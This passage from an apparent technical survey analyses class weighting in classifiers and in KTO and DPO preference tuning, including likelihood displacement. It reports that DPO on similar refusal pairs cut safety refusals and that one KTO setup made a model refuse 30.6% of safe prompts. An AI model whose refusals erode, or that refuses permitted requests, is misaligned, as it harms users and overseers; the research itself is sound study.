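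Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, for 40 epochs on 91,324 X-ray images, each labelled with one of 14 conditions or with no finding. For photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer, which has an architecture similar to that of language models, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. In each experiment, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. For the X-rays, they also tested weights inversely proportional to class frequency. They ran every setting five times and scaled the weights so that the loss before training was comparable.

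The table gives average results at each method's best point in training. For the total ratio, the emphasised class counts as positive and all others as negative.

| Emphasised class | Share of training images | Total ratio | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ordinary training then adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
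| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 2.4 | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 10.5% | 11.6 | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| All X-ray classes equally | – | – | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 11 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 1 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Adjustment after ordinary training had the lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia, its loss was lower at every epoch and in every run, and both methods reached their best loss within ten epochs, so a different stopping time would not have reversed the result. In every row except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. The size of the advantage does not follow the total ratio, since it differs between infiltration and cats, which both have a ratio of about 11.

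Adjustment had a smaller effect on decisions. Autor and colleagues scored the final labels by giving a correct label in the emphasised class 99 times as much credit as a correct label in any other class. Adjustment raised this score from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, from 0.960 to 0.969 for maple trees, and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats. The score did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

These results warrant some caution for two reasons. At a share of 0.3%, the X-ray test set would have contained only about 55 images of pneumonia, and the five runs measure how much the result varies with the randomness of training, not how much it would vary with other patients. Autor and colleagues also kept standard training settings for both losses, so some of the gap might disappear if, for example, the learning rate were tuned for weighted training.

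Weighting was still better than ignoring the costs, since the ordinary pneumonia models, without adjustment, did worse on the weighted loss than the weighted models.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the gap by dividing a classifier's task into learning, which is estimating how likely each class is for a given image, and choosing, which is turning those likelihoods into an output. A network need not work in two stages, but the division makes it possible to ask what a loss rewards in each part.

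Their main theorem assumes that utilities are never negative, that every class has at least one label with positive utility, and that the original loss is strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probabilities minimises it. Under the utility-weighted loss, the best output for each label is then that label's expected utility divided by the sum of all labels' expected utilities. Picking the highest output therefore gives the right decision, as users of weighted training intend.

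The theorem does not establish that a weighted loss is good for learning. To study whether it is, Autor and colleagues calculate the loss that remains when a model makes the best use of what it has learned. The reward for learning is the amount by which better information lowers this loss.

Suppose a group of X-rays has an average pneumonia risk of 50%, and a model could learn to divide it into two equal halves with risks of 20% and 80%. Under the ordinary log loss, this would reduce the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500, or by 28%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the loss would fall from 2.80 to 2.39, or by 15%. The reduction is smaller because the weighted model's output barely changes over this range of risks. If only pneumonia had any weight, the best output would always be pneumonia, and learning to separate the halves would not reduce the loss at all.

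Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because developers would normally lower the learning rate to compensate. But weights do not always harm learning. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. For example, if a group with an average risk of 1% consists of two halves with risks of 0.2% and 1.8%, learning to distinguish them reduces the ordinary loss by about 7% and the weighted loss by 15%.

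This exception makes the pneumonia result harder to explain, since most X-rays show no pneumonia and presumably carry a low risk of it. In a related study with two classes, pneumonia or not, the harm from weighting was statistically significant but small. Autor and colleagues suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes. That is plausible, but the experiments do not directly measure the incentive to learn.

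Statistical noise is another possible cause. At a share of 0.3%, fewer than 200 pneumonia images would have carried almost a quarter of the total weight in training, so the model may have relied too much on their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues discuss a related argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise, and object that by that argument ordinary training should give better results even without adjustment. This objection is not decisive, because a model can estimate the true probabilities more precisely and still need an adjustment to do well on a weighted loss.

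Zhao and Thrampoulidis's findings seem to support the opposite conclusion, since weights helped their network learn rare classes sooner. However, they compared weighting with unadjusted ordinary training, which weighting also beat in the pneumonia experiment. On X-rays, weights that equalised the classes did worse than adjustment.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of method often matters little. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared several forms of cost-sensitive training on five datasets in which each example had its own cost. The differences were small and did not consistently favor any method. Fine-tuning the underlying network reduced costs much more than any cost-sensitive method applied to a frozen network. Weighted training seems to offer little advantage over a correction applied after training, and in some settings it is harmful.

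### What may carry over to language models

Preference tuning is usually short. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes one epoch of DPO on 150,000 to 260,000 answer pairs and notes that tuning beyond a certain point reduced performance. *GAW-PO* (2026) followed that recipe for all the existing methods it compared, including DPO and KTO. Some runs are longer, such as the three epochs in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), but still far shorter than the hundreds of epochs after which weights stopped mattering for image classifiers. Preference tuning therefore probably stays within the early phase in normal use, where weights still have an effect.

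Older evidence on DPO is compatible with this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that training rarely changed which of two answers was more probable under the model, and that it ended far from the theoretical optimum. This support is indirect because DPO measures change relative to the reference model, so its loss on a pair can become small while the worse answer remains more probable.

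The number of epochs is only a rough guide to how closely a model has fitted its training data. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) reports a DPO run on a small Qwen model with 20% of the preference labels flipped. Between epochs 4 and 8, the training loss fell from 0.33 to 0.11, while the loss on new pairs rose from 0.68 to 0.73, worse than the 0.69 expected from random guessing. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 57% to 54%. After only a few epochs, the model was memorising its training pairs, including the wrong labels. Model size may also matter, since *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weights affected larger networks less than smaller ones. A large language model might therefore leave the early phase sooner than the cat-and-dog networks did.

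Autor and colleagues' remedy is harder to apply to language models. An X-ray classifier gives a probability for each condition, and a developer can adjust those probabilities or move a threshold after training. A language model gives probabilities for tokens, and none of them is the probability that an answer is false or harmful. Weighted training may therefore be the more practical way to make a language model treat some errors as worse than others, even if it is an inefficient way to learn. This too is an inference, since the image experiments did not involve generated text.

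Developers can sometimes create the missing threshold. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model with a special token that marks refusals. The token's probability indicates how likely a refusal is to be necessary, so a developer can set a threshold on it to make the model refuse more or less often without retraining. Separate tokens can control different kinds of refusal. This makes the classical approach usable for a decision that developers can identify in advance and tie to one token. It would be much harder for factual accuracy, because a long answer may contain dozens of claims and each could be wrong in a different way.

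## Separate weights for approved and disapproved answers in KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) resembles a weighted classifier more than most alignment methods do. Each training example has a prompt, one answer and a label, approved or disapproved, and the developer sets a weight for each label. The labels need not be equally common. KTO is therefore a good test of the usual remedy for class imbalance, which is to give the rarer class a larger weight so that both classes have about the same total weight.

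### The loss and its reference point

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, become less sensitive to further gains or losses the further they are from that point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person valued a gain of z at z^0.88 and a loss of z at −2.25 · z^0.88, where the factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion.

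Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to answers. The "outcome" is r, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. They replace the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the S-shaped logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a). The loss on one example is then

approved answer: w₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

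disapproved answer: w₋ · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

Here z₀ is the reference point and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The loss falls when an approved answer becomes more probable or a disapproved answer becomes less probable.

In theory, z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference model. Computing it properly would mean sampling new answers at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. If the model makes an approved answer more likely only by making similar text more likely for every prompt, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn what makes that answer suit its prompt.

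### What the weights multiply

For an approved answer, let s = σ(β(r − z₀)). Its contribution to the update is

w₊ · β · s(1 − s) · ∇log π(answer | prompt)

A disapproved answer contributes the same expression with w₋ in place of w₊ and a minus sign in front. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when r equals z₀ and approaches zero as r moves away from z₀ in either direction. An answer that the model already handles well or very badly therefore has almost no effect on KTO training.

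A weighted log loss would treat hard examples differently from KTO. Suppose β is 0.1 and an approved answer of 200 tokens has an r that is 50 below the reference point, as if each token were about 22% less likely than at that point. Compared with an answer at the reference point, this answer would get almost twice the push under a log loss, −log s, but gets only about 3% of the push under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because an approved answer with a very low probability under the model may be mislabeled. They also acknowledge that KTO may ignore hard examples that the model needs to learn from.

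The real balance between approved and disapproved answers can therefore be very different from the nominal weights. If w₊ is 2 and w₋ is 1, but the approved answers have moved 30 above the reference point while the disapproved ones are still at it, each approved answer gets 0.36 times the push of a disapproved one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which adapts KTO to an ordinary binary classifier, also lists the damping of confident examples and the class weights as separate differences from log loss.

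The weights still have one property that the classical theory predicts. Suppose a share p of raters approve an answer and the rest disapprove, and hold the reference point fixed. The average loss is

p · w₊ · (1 − s) + (1 − p) · w₋ · s

This loss is linear in s, so its minimum is at one end of the range of s. Training should make the answer more likely if p exceeds w₋/(w₊ + w₋) and less likely otherwise. With w = w₊/w₋, the threshold is 1/(1 + w), the same as for a weighted classifier. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for equal weights, where KTO follows the majority.

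But the formula for distorted probabilities does not apply to KTO. If 40% of raters approve and w is 2, a weighted log loss is lowest at s = 0.57, from which a developer could recover the 40%. The KTO loss is lowest at s = 1, as it would be if 90% had approved. So KTO weights can shift a decision by a calculable amount, at least in theory, but a developer cannot use the classical correction to undo their effect on the model's probabilities.

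The shape of the loss also affects benchmark scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-SFT, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a log loss lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 42.5 and the BBH score from 52.6 to 43.2. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered both scores by about four points. Removing the curve altogether, so that no example ever lost influence, lowered the BBH score to 6.1.

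### The recommended ratio and a sweep of weights

Both weights are 1 by default. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a total ratio between 1 and 1.5, based on their experiments. The best value depended on the data. When they unbalanced a mixture of three preference datasets, a total ratio of 4:3 worked best whichever class was rarer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with scored answers, 1:1 worked best. The documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, gives the narrower range of 1:1 to 4:3. It presents the weights as a way to counter imbalance, but also says that KTO weights the two kinds of answer asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion.

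In the most detailed published test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-SFT on UltraFeedback for one epoch, varying w₊ and keeping w₋ at 1. Each pair supplied one approved and one disapproved answer, so the ratio of total approved weight to total disapproved weight equaled w₊. The other two benchmarks in the table are MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and HumanEval, which covers programming.

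| Weight on approved answers | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on three of the four tests. A weight of 1 is at the edge of the recommended range, but 1.33, which is well inside it, scored seven points lower than 1 on BBH. The range is evidently a starting point for a search rather than a reliable optimum.

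The GSM8K scores for weights of 0.75, 1 and 1.33 are too close to distinguish. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 problems, and a score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The fall to 43.0 at a weight of 2 is more likely to be real, and the 22-point drop on BBH at a weight of 0.5 is far too large to be sampling noise.

MMLU scores varied by at most 1.2 points across the sweep, so the weights hardly affected the model's general knowledge. BBH counts only exact matches, so a model can lose points by presenting its answers differently as well as by reasoning worse. The sweep can't show how much each contributed to the drop in BBH scores.

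The best weight also depends on the rest of the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a version of KTO that drops the reference model to save memory, using the same data as in the main sweep. They set w₊ to 1.75 and found that changing it to 1.5 or 2 lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores by several points. If a weight only corrected for class frequencies or reflected how serious each kind of error is, there would be no reason for its best value to change with the design of the loss.

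### Loss aversion

A method that copied the median person's loss aversion would weight each disapproved answer 2.25 times as heavily as an approved one, for a per-response ratio of 0.44. The nearest setting in the sweep, 0.5, had the lowest BBH score. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that, after correcting for imbalance, sensitivity to gains works better than sensitivity to losses. They attribute this to most benchmarks rewarding good answers more than they punish bad ones. On UltraFeedback, though, neither asymmetry beat equal weights, so the evidence against loss aversion is stronger than the evidence for favoring gains.

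The comparison with human psychology is also loose. Loss aversion in prospect theory applies to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO's weights depend on the label. An approved answer can be below the reference point for much of training and still get the weight for gains. The two schemes would match only if training ended with every approved answer above the reference point and every disapproved one below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that future work explore weights that depend on where an answer currently is relative to that point, and they note that people probably don't value text the way they value money.

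*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends loss-averse weighting on different grounds. It argues that a disapproval decisively rules out a region of possible answers, while an approval only weakly indicates one good answer among infinitely many. The paper cites KTO's asymmetric weights as support, but KTO's default weights are equal and its recommended range favours approved answers. The reasoning also has a gap, because the probability taken from a ruled-out answer may go to other bad ones. Even if a disapproval did carry more information, that wouldn't mean each one should have a larger weight.

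Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst answers matters most. They suggest that a total ratio below 1 may work better for these tasks, but they offer no experiment. Later work is related but doesn't settle the question. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), halving the weight on harmful prompts lowered two safety scores from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. But this study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so it had no negative signal to strengthen or weaken.

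*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used KTO to reduce toxicity in a model for Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. It compared training datasets, not weights. The model refused 1.0% of safe prompts after supervised fine-tuning and KTO on both safe and unsafe prompts, but 30.6% when the KTO stage used only unsafe prompts. In that smaller dataset, every approved answer was a safe reply to an unsafe prompt, typically a refusal, and every disapproved answer was an unsafe reply. Both signals pushed the model towards refusal, so no choice of weights could have taught it when to help.

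Their experiment also showed how the balance can shift by accident. When Lim and colleagues applied KTO without fine-tuning the model first, its divergence from the reference model spiked and it performed worse on the unsafe examples. They suspect that the spike made training favour approved answers over disapproved ones. The gradient makes this plausible. If β is 0.1 and a disapproved answer has an r of −10, a jump in z₀ from 0 to 50 reduces the push against that answer by a factor of 80, even though w₋ has not changed.

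Lim and colleagues adjusted how the reference point enters the loss, which made training steadier but did not clearly improve the results. Toxic replies fell from 5.5% to 5.1%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 3.4% to 3.9%. Other researchers have also changed parts of KTO that affect the balance indirectly. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) favours a rival method, Binary Classifier Optimization, on the grounds that every example keeps a useful gradient when the reference point is an average over the approved and disapproved answers in the batch. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) varies β with the type of question but keeps the two class weights constant.

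### When one kind of answer is scarce

To test whether KTO could handle imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the approved answers before training Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They kept w₋ at 1 and raised w₊ to 13.33. With one approved answer for every ten disapproved ones, the ratio of total approved weight to total disapproved weight was 13.33 × 1/10, or about 1.33, which is the 4:3 they recommend for these data. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full dataset.

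This is encouraging, but DPO was an easy method to beat here. When Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared alignment methods in the same paper, those methods, including DPO, brought almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The comparison with DPO also does not show how much the weight of 13.33 contributed, since that would require testing KTO on the same unbalanced data at other weights.

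*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether weights can make up for missing data. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability of an answer is impractical to compute in such a model, so Jindal and colleagues substituted an estimate of a lower bound on its logarithm (the ELBO) and called the method ELBO-KTO. They also used the batch average of r as the reference point.

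They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, LLaDA, on about 13,500 labelled answers. An AI judge preferred the answers of the model trained on the full dataset to those of the original model 65.9% of the time, counting ties as half. They then removed increasing numbers of either approved or disapproved answers, each time setting the weights so that the total ratio stayed at 1. Removing approved answers did much more harm than removing disapproved ones, though the effects should have been the same if only the total ratio mattered.

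Jindal and colleagues interpret this as the same sensitivity to gains that Ethayarajh and colleagues reported, but the earlier finding concerns how heavily to weight a given set of answers. ELBO-KTO kept the total weights equal and varied how many distinct answers contributed to them. Its result suggests that a varied set of approved answers is more valuable than an equally varied set of disapproved ones, but it is not evidence for raising the weight on approved answers above the balancing value. Jindal and colleagues leave the choice of weights to future work.

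A more extreme experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) discarded 99% of either the approved or the disapproved answers in a dataset of about 170,000 pairs. They used KTO to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the remaining data and had an AI judge compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The model won 48.33% of comparisons when disapproved answers were scarce but only 22.56% when approved answers were scarce. With few approved answers, it often produced repeated and meaningless tokens, and making β ten or a hundred times larger did not help.

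These figures are weak evidence about KTO's weights. With equal weights, the total ratio would have been about 0.01 when approved answers were scarce, and reaching the recommended range would have required a w₊ of 100 to 150. Guo and colleagues describe changing β in this test but don't mention adjusting the weights this way.

The results for their own method, PRO, are more informative. PRO subtracts the average label from each label, much as GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the positive and negative masses are always equal and the total ratio is 1. A separate coefficient controls how strongly a second term holds the model near its reference. With approved answers scarce, PRO won only 5.57% of comparisons when this coefficient was 2.5, but 57.21% when it was 17.5, better than the 53.37% it achieved with all the data. The total ratio was 1 throughout, so balancing the classes was not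 enough to make training work. It also mattered how far the model could move from its reference when it had so few approved answers to learn from.

### How well the imbalance prediction holds

Classical theory correctly predicts the rough size of the weights. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, the best ratio of approved to disapproved weight per response rose as approved answers became rarer, while the best ratio of total weights stayed between 1:1 and 4:3. A developer can therefore choose sensible starting weights from the class counts alone.

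The theory also explains why weights cannot replace missing answers, because giving an example more weight is like repeating it, which adds no information. This would account for some of the damage in the tests by Jindal and Guo, but it applies equally to both classes, so it doesn't explain why approved answers were harder to replace. A likely reason, which doesn't apply to binary classifiers, is that an approved answer shows the model where to put probability, while a disapproved one shows only where to remove it.

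Researchers chose these weights for their benchmark scores rather than to represent how much worse one error is than another. The experiments did not measure calibration or check whether changing w moves the model's decision threshold to the predicted value of 1/(1 + w). Researchers could test the prediction by training on answers with known approval rates and observing which ones become more likely as the weights change.

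## Paired comparisons in DPO

KTO scores each answer separately, whereas DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely, even though its loss treats the two answers symmetrically and so appears to balance the positive and negative signals automatically. Researchers have proposed many ways to strengthen the positive signal or weaken the negative one.

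### The loss and its gradient

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the RLHF objective, which penalizes drift from the reference model with strength β. The best policy for a given reward multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Conversely, any policy implies a reward for each answer, equal to βr plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Here r is the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, which KTO also uses.

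Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. The constant cancels in the difference. Write r₊ for the preferred answer, r₋ for the dispreferred one and m for the margin r₊ − r₋. The loss on a pair is then

L = −log σ(βm)

Its derivative with respect to m is −β · σ(−βm). The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through the two log-probabilities, and the update is

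change in parameters ∝ β · σ(−βm) · [∇log π(preferred | x) − ∇log π(dispreferred | x)]

The two gradients have equal and opposite coefficients, so the per-response ratio and the total ratio are both 1 for every pair throughout training. The factor σ(−βm) is 0.5 when the margin m is zero and shrinks as the margin grows, which weakens both signals. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

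### Which answer moves faster

DPO appears to treat the two answers unequally if its loss is differentiated with respect to their probabilities instead of their log-probabilities. The derivatives are −βσ(−βm)/π₊ for the preferred answer and βσ(−βm)/π₋ for the dispreferred one, so the ratio of their magnitudes is π₋/π₊. If the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the other, the loss is ten times as steep in the dispreferred answer's probability as in the preferred answer's. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, derived a similar ratio and concluded that DPO lowers the probability of bad answers faster than it raises that of good ones. *InfoPO* (2025) adds that the gradient for the dispreferred answer becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero.

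That conclusion does not follow from the ratio, because training adjusts parameters rather than probabilities. The gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, so a small π₋ shrinks the gradient by as much as 1/π₋ enlarges it. The two factors cancel, which leaves the balanced update above.

How fast each answer actually moves depends on the model. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token with its own adjustable score. A small DPO step raises the preferred token's score by c and lowers the other's by c, which changes their log-probabilities as follows:

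preferred token: c(1 − π₊ + π₋)

dispreferred token: −c(1 + π₊ − π₋)

If the preferred token has probability 0.6 and the dispreferred token 0.1, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 0.5c and the dispreferred token's falls by 1.5c. The preferred token's probability still changes more, rising by 0.30c while the dispreferred token's falls by 0.15c. If the two starting probabilities are swapped, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 1.5c and the dispreferred token's falls by 0.5c. Whole answers have such small probabilities that, if each had its own score, their log-probabilities would move at almost the same speed.

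The positive and negative signals can differ in strength once the two answers diverge and their tokens follow different text. According to *GAW-PO*, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token predicted with 90% confidence therefore contributes 0.2, while one predicted with 10% contributes 1.8. As a result, pairing a fluent preferred answer with an odd dispreferred one can produce a weak positive signal and a strong negative one, even though their coefficients are equal.

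Neither effect explains why preferred answers lose probability. In the single-token model, 1 − π₊ + π₋ is never negative, so the preferred token can't become less likely. The explanation has to involve parameters that the answers share.

### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss depends on the two answers' log-probabilities only through their difference. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability from −10 to −12 and the other's from −11 to −16, so the gap widens from 1 to 4. If the starting model is the reference, m rises from 0 to 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. But the preferred answer is now about a seventh as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had stayed at −10 and the other had fallen to −14.

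DPO can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred answers, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Any probability the preferred answers lose must go to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are equally good, for example different wordings of the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues tested where the probability went, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and call for a one-token answer. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten such runs, each with a different prompt.

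| Model | Training preference | Preferred token's probability, start → lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

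The worst shifts happened when the two tokens had similar meanings. A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden vector that represents the text so far. In a one-dimensional example, each vector is a single number on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden value in the direction of their difference, −2 − (−3) = +1. A step of that size changes the three scores by −3, −2 and +3. The score for "No" increases relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" increases relative to both.

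Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too. Razin and colleagues proved for a simplified model that the more closely the two tokens' vectors align, the more the update pushes down the preferred token's probability. For longer answers, they compute a similarity score by summing each answer's hidden vectors over its tokens, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, a measure of how much the wording differs, did not predict the losses.

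Lost probability may also go to the answer that was already most likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this squeezing effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of every answer except the one the model is most confident in. This could be a problem for mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO harmed mathematical reasoning and notes that only a few answers to such problems are correct.

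Papers do not always use the term "displacement" in the same way. *ACPO* (2026), which limits the negative signal in models that handle images and text, reports displacement in a DPO run where the implied reward fell to about +2 for preferred answers and −25 for dispreferred ones. A positive reward means the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model. Their likelihood had fallen from its peak early in training, which is a milder problem than ending below the starting point.

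### Refusals that weakened during safety training

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from each model and used a judge model to label refusals. They always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs.

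The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on the remaining prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Those pairs could not teach the model to refuse instead of complying, and they resemble the pair in the "No" and "Never" experiment. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from varied models did not cause displacement or reduce refusals. So the failure depends heavily on the data, but risky data is easy to produce because developers often sample both answers from one model.

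Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further, so choosing better pairs was more effective than adding positive signal to poor ones. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

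Changing the loss can also limit displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred answers that had become less likely in the first epoch. In one experiment, 99.6% of them kept becoming less likely through the fourth epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO, the paper's alternative. In another experiment, the shares were 35.6% and 1.6%.

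### Reweighting the two answers

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace DPO's weaknesses to the ratio π₋/π₊. They argue that the loss puts too much emphasis on the dispreferred answer, which makes training more sensitive to noisy labels and to differences between the training answers and the model's own. Their remedy multiplies r₊ by λ and r₋ by 1 − λ inside the loss, where

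λ = log π₋ / (log π₊ + log π₋)

The preferred answer gets more weight when the dispreferred answer is less likely. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets and scored its answers with learned reward and cost models.

| Dataset | Method | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | DPO | −0.69 | −1.94 |
| SafeRLHF | Reweighted DPO | 0.78 | −4.13 |
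| Anthropic HH | DPO | 1.38 | −2.98 |
| Anthropic HH | Reweighted DPO | 1.45 | −3.81 |

The gains are sizeable in three of the four comparisons, but they offer little support for the diagnosis. The analysis assumes that the gradients of different answers' scores are nearly orthogonal, so changing one score barely affects the others. Under that assumption, training on a single pair can't lower the score of its preferred answer, so the theory excludes the mechanism that Razin and colleagues identified. According to the introduction, the imbalance also makes DPO overestimate answers unlike the training data, but a later theorem suggests that DPO often overestimates them less than a balanced loss would.

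The correction is also much smaller than the supposed imbalance. If the preferred and dispreferred answers have log-probabilities of −12 and −16, the loss is about 55 times as steep in the dispreferred answer's probability as in the preferred answer's, but their weights are 0.57 and 0.43, a per-response ratio of 1.33. An answer's log-probability falls roughly in proportion to its length, so λ mostly gives more weight to preferred answers that are shorter than the dispreferred ones. This may help for a different reason, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high similarity scores often had a longer dispreferred answer.

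A version that followed the theory more closely, by balancing the gradients in both directions, did best on a toy problem but slightly worse than DPO on SafeRLHF, where its training was unstable. When the two log-probabilities are equal, both weights are 0.5, which is the same as ordinary DPO with half the β. Ma and colleagues do not describe a search over β or the learning rate, so part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model.

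### Weights on the tokens of the rejected answer

A rejected answer can contain correct facts and useful intermediate steps, but DPO penalises all of it. *GAW-PO*, published in October 2026, gives each rejected token its own weight according to whether penalising it would interfere with learning the preferred answer. It computes the weights once, before training:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to the starting model and use them only to measure gradients.
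2. For each pair, find the direction in these parameters that makes the preferred answer more likely. Average these directions over the whole dataset.
3. For each rejected token, find the direction that makes that token more likely. Take its dot product with the direction from its own pair and with the average direction, and call the larger result s.
4. Divide s by the largest absolute value in the same answer and set the weight to σ(−s/max|s|).

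A high s means that penalising the token would work against the preferred answer, so the token gets a low weight. In one example, "acid" had a low weight where a rejected chemistry answer used it correctly and a high weight where the answer used it incorrectly. The quotient lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the most heavily penalised token gets less than the full DPO penalty. Rejected tokens had an average weight of 0.489, while preferred tokens kept a weight of 1, so for answers of equal length the per-response ratio of preferred to rejected weight was about 2.

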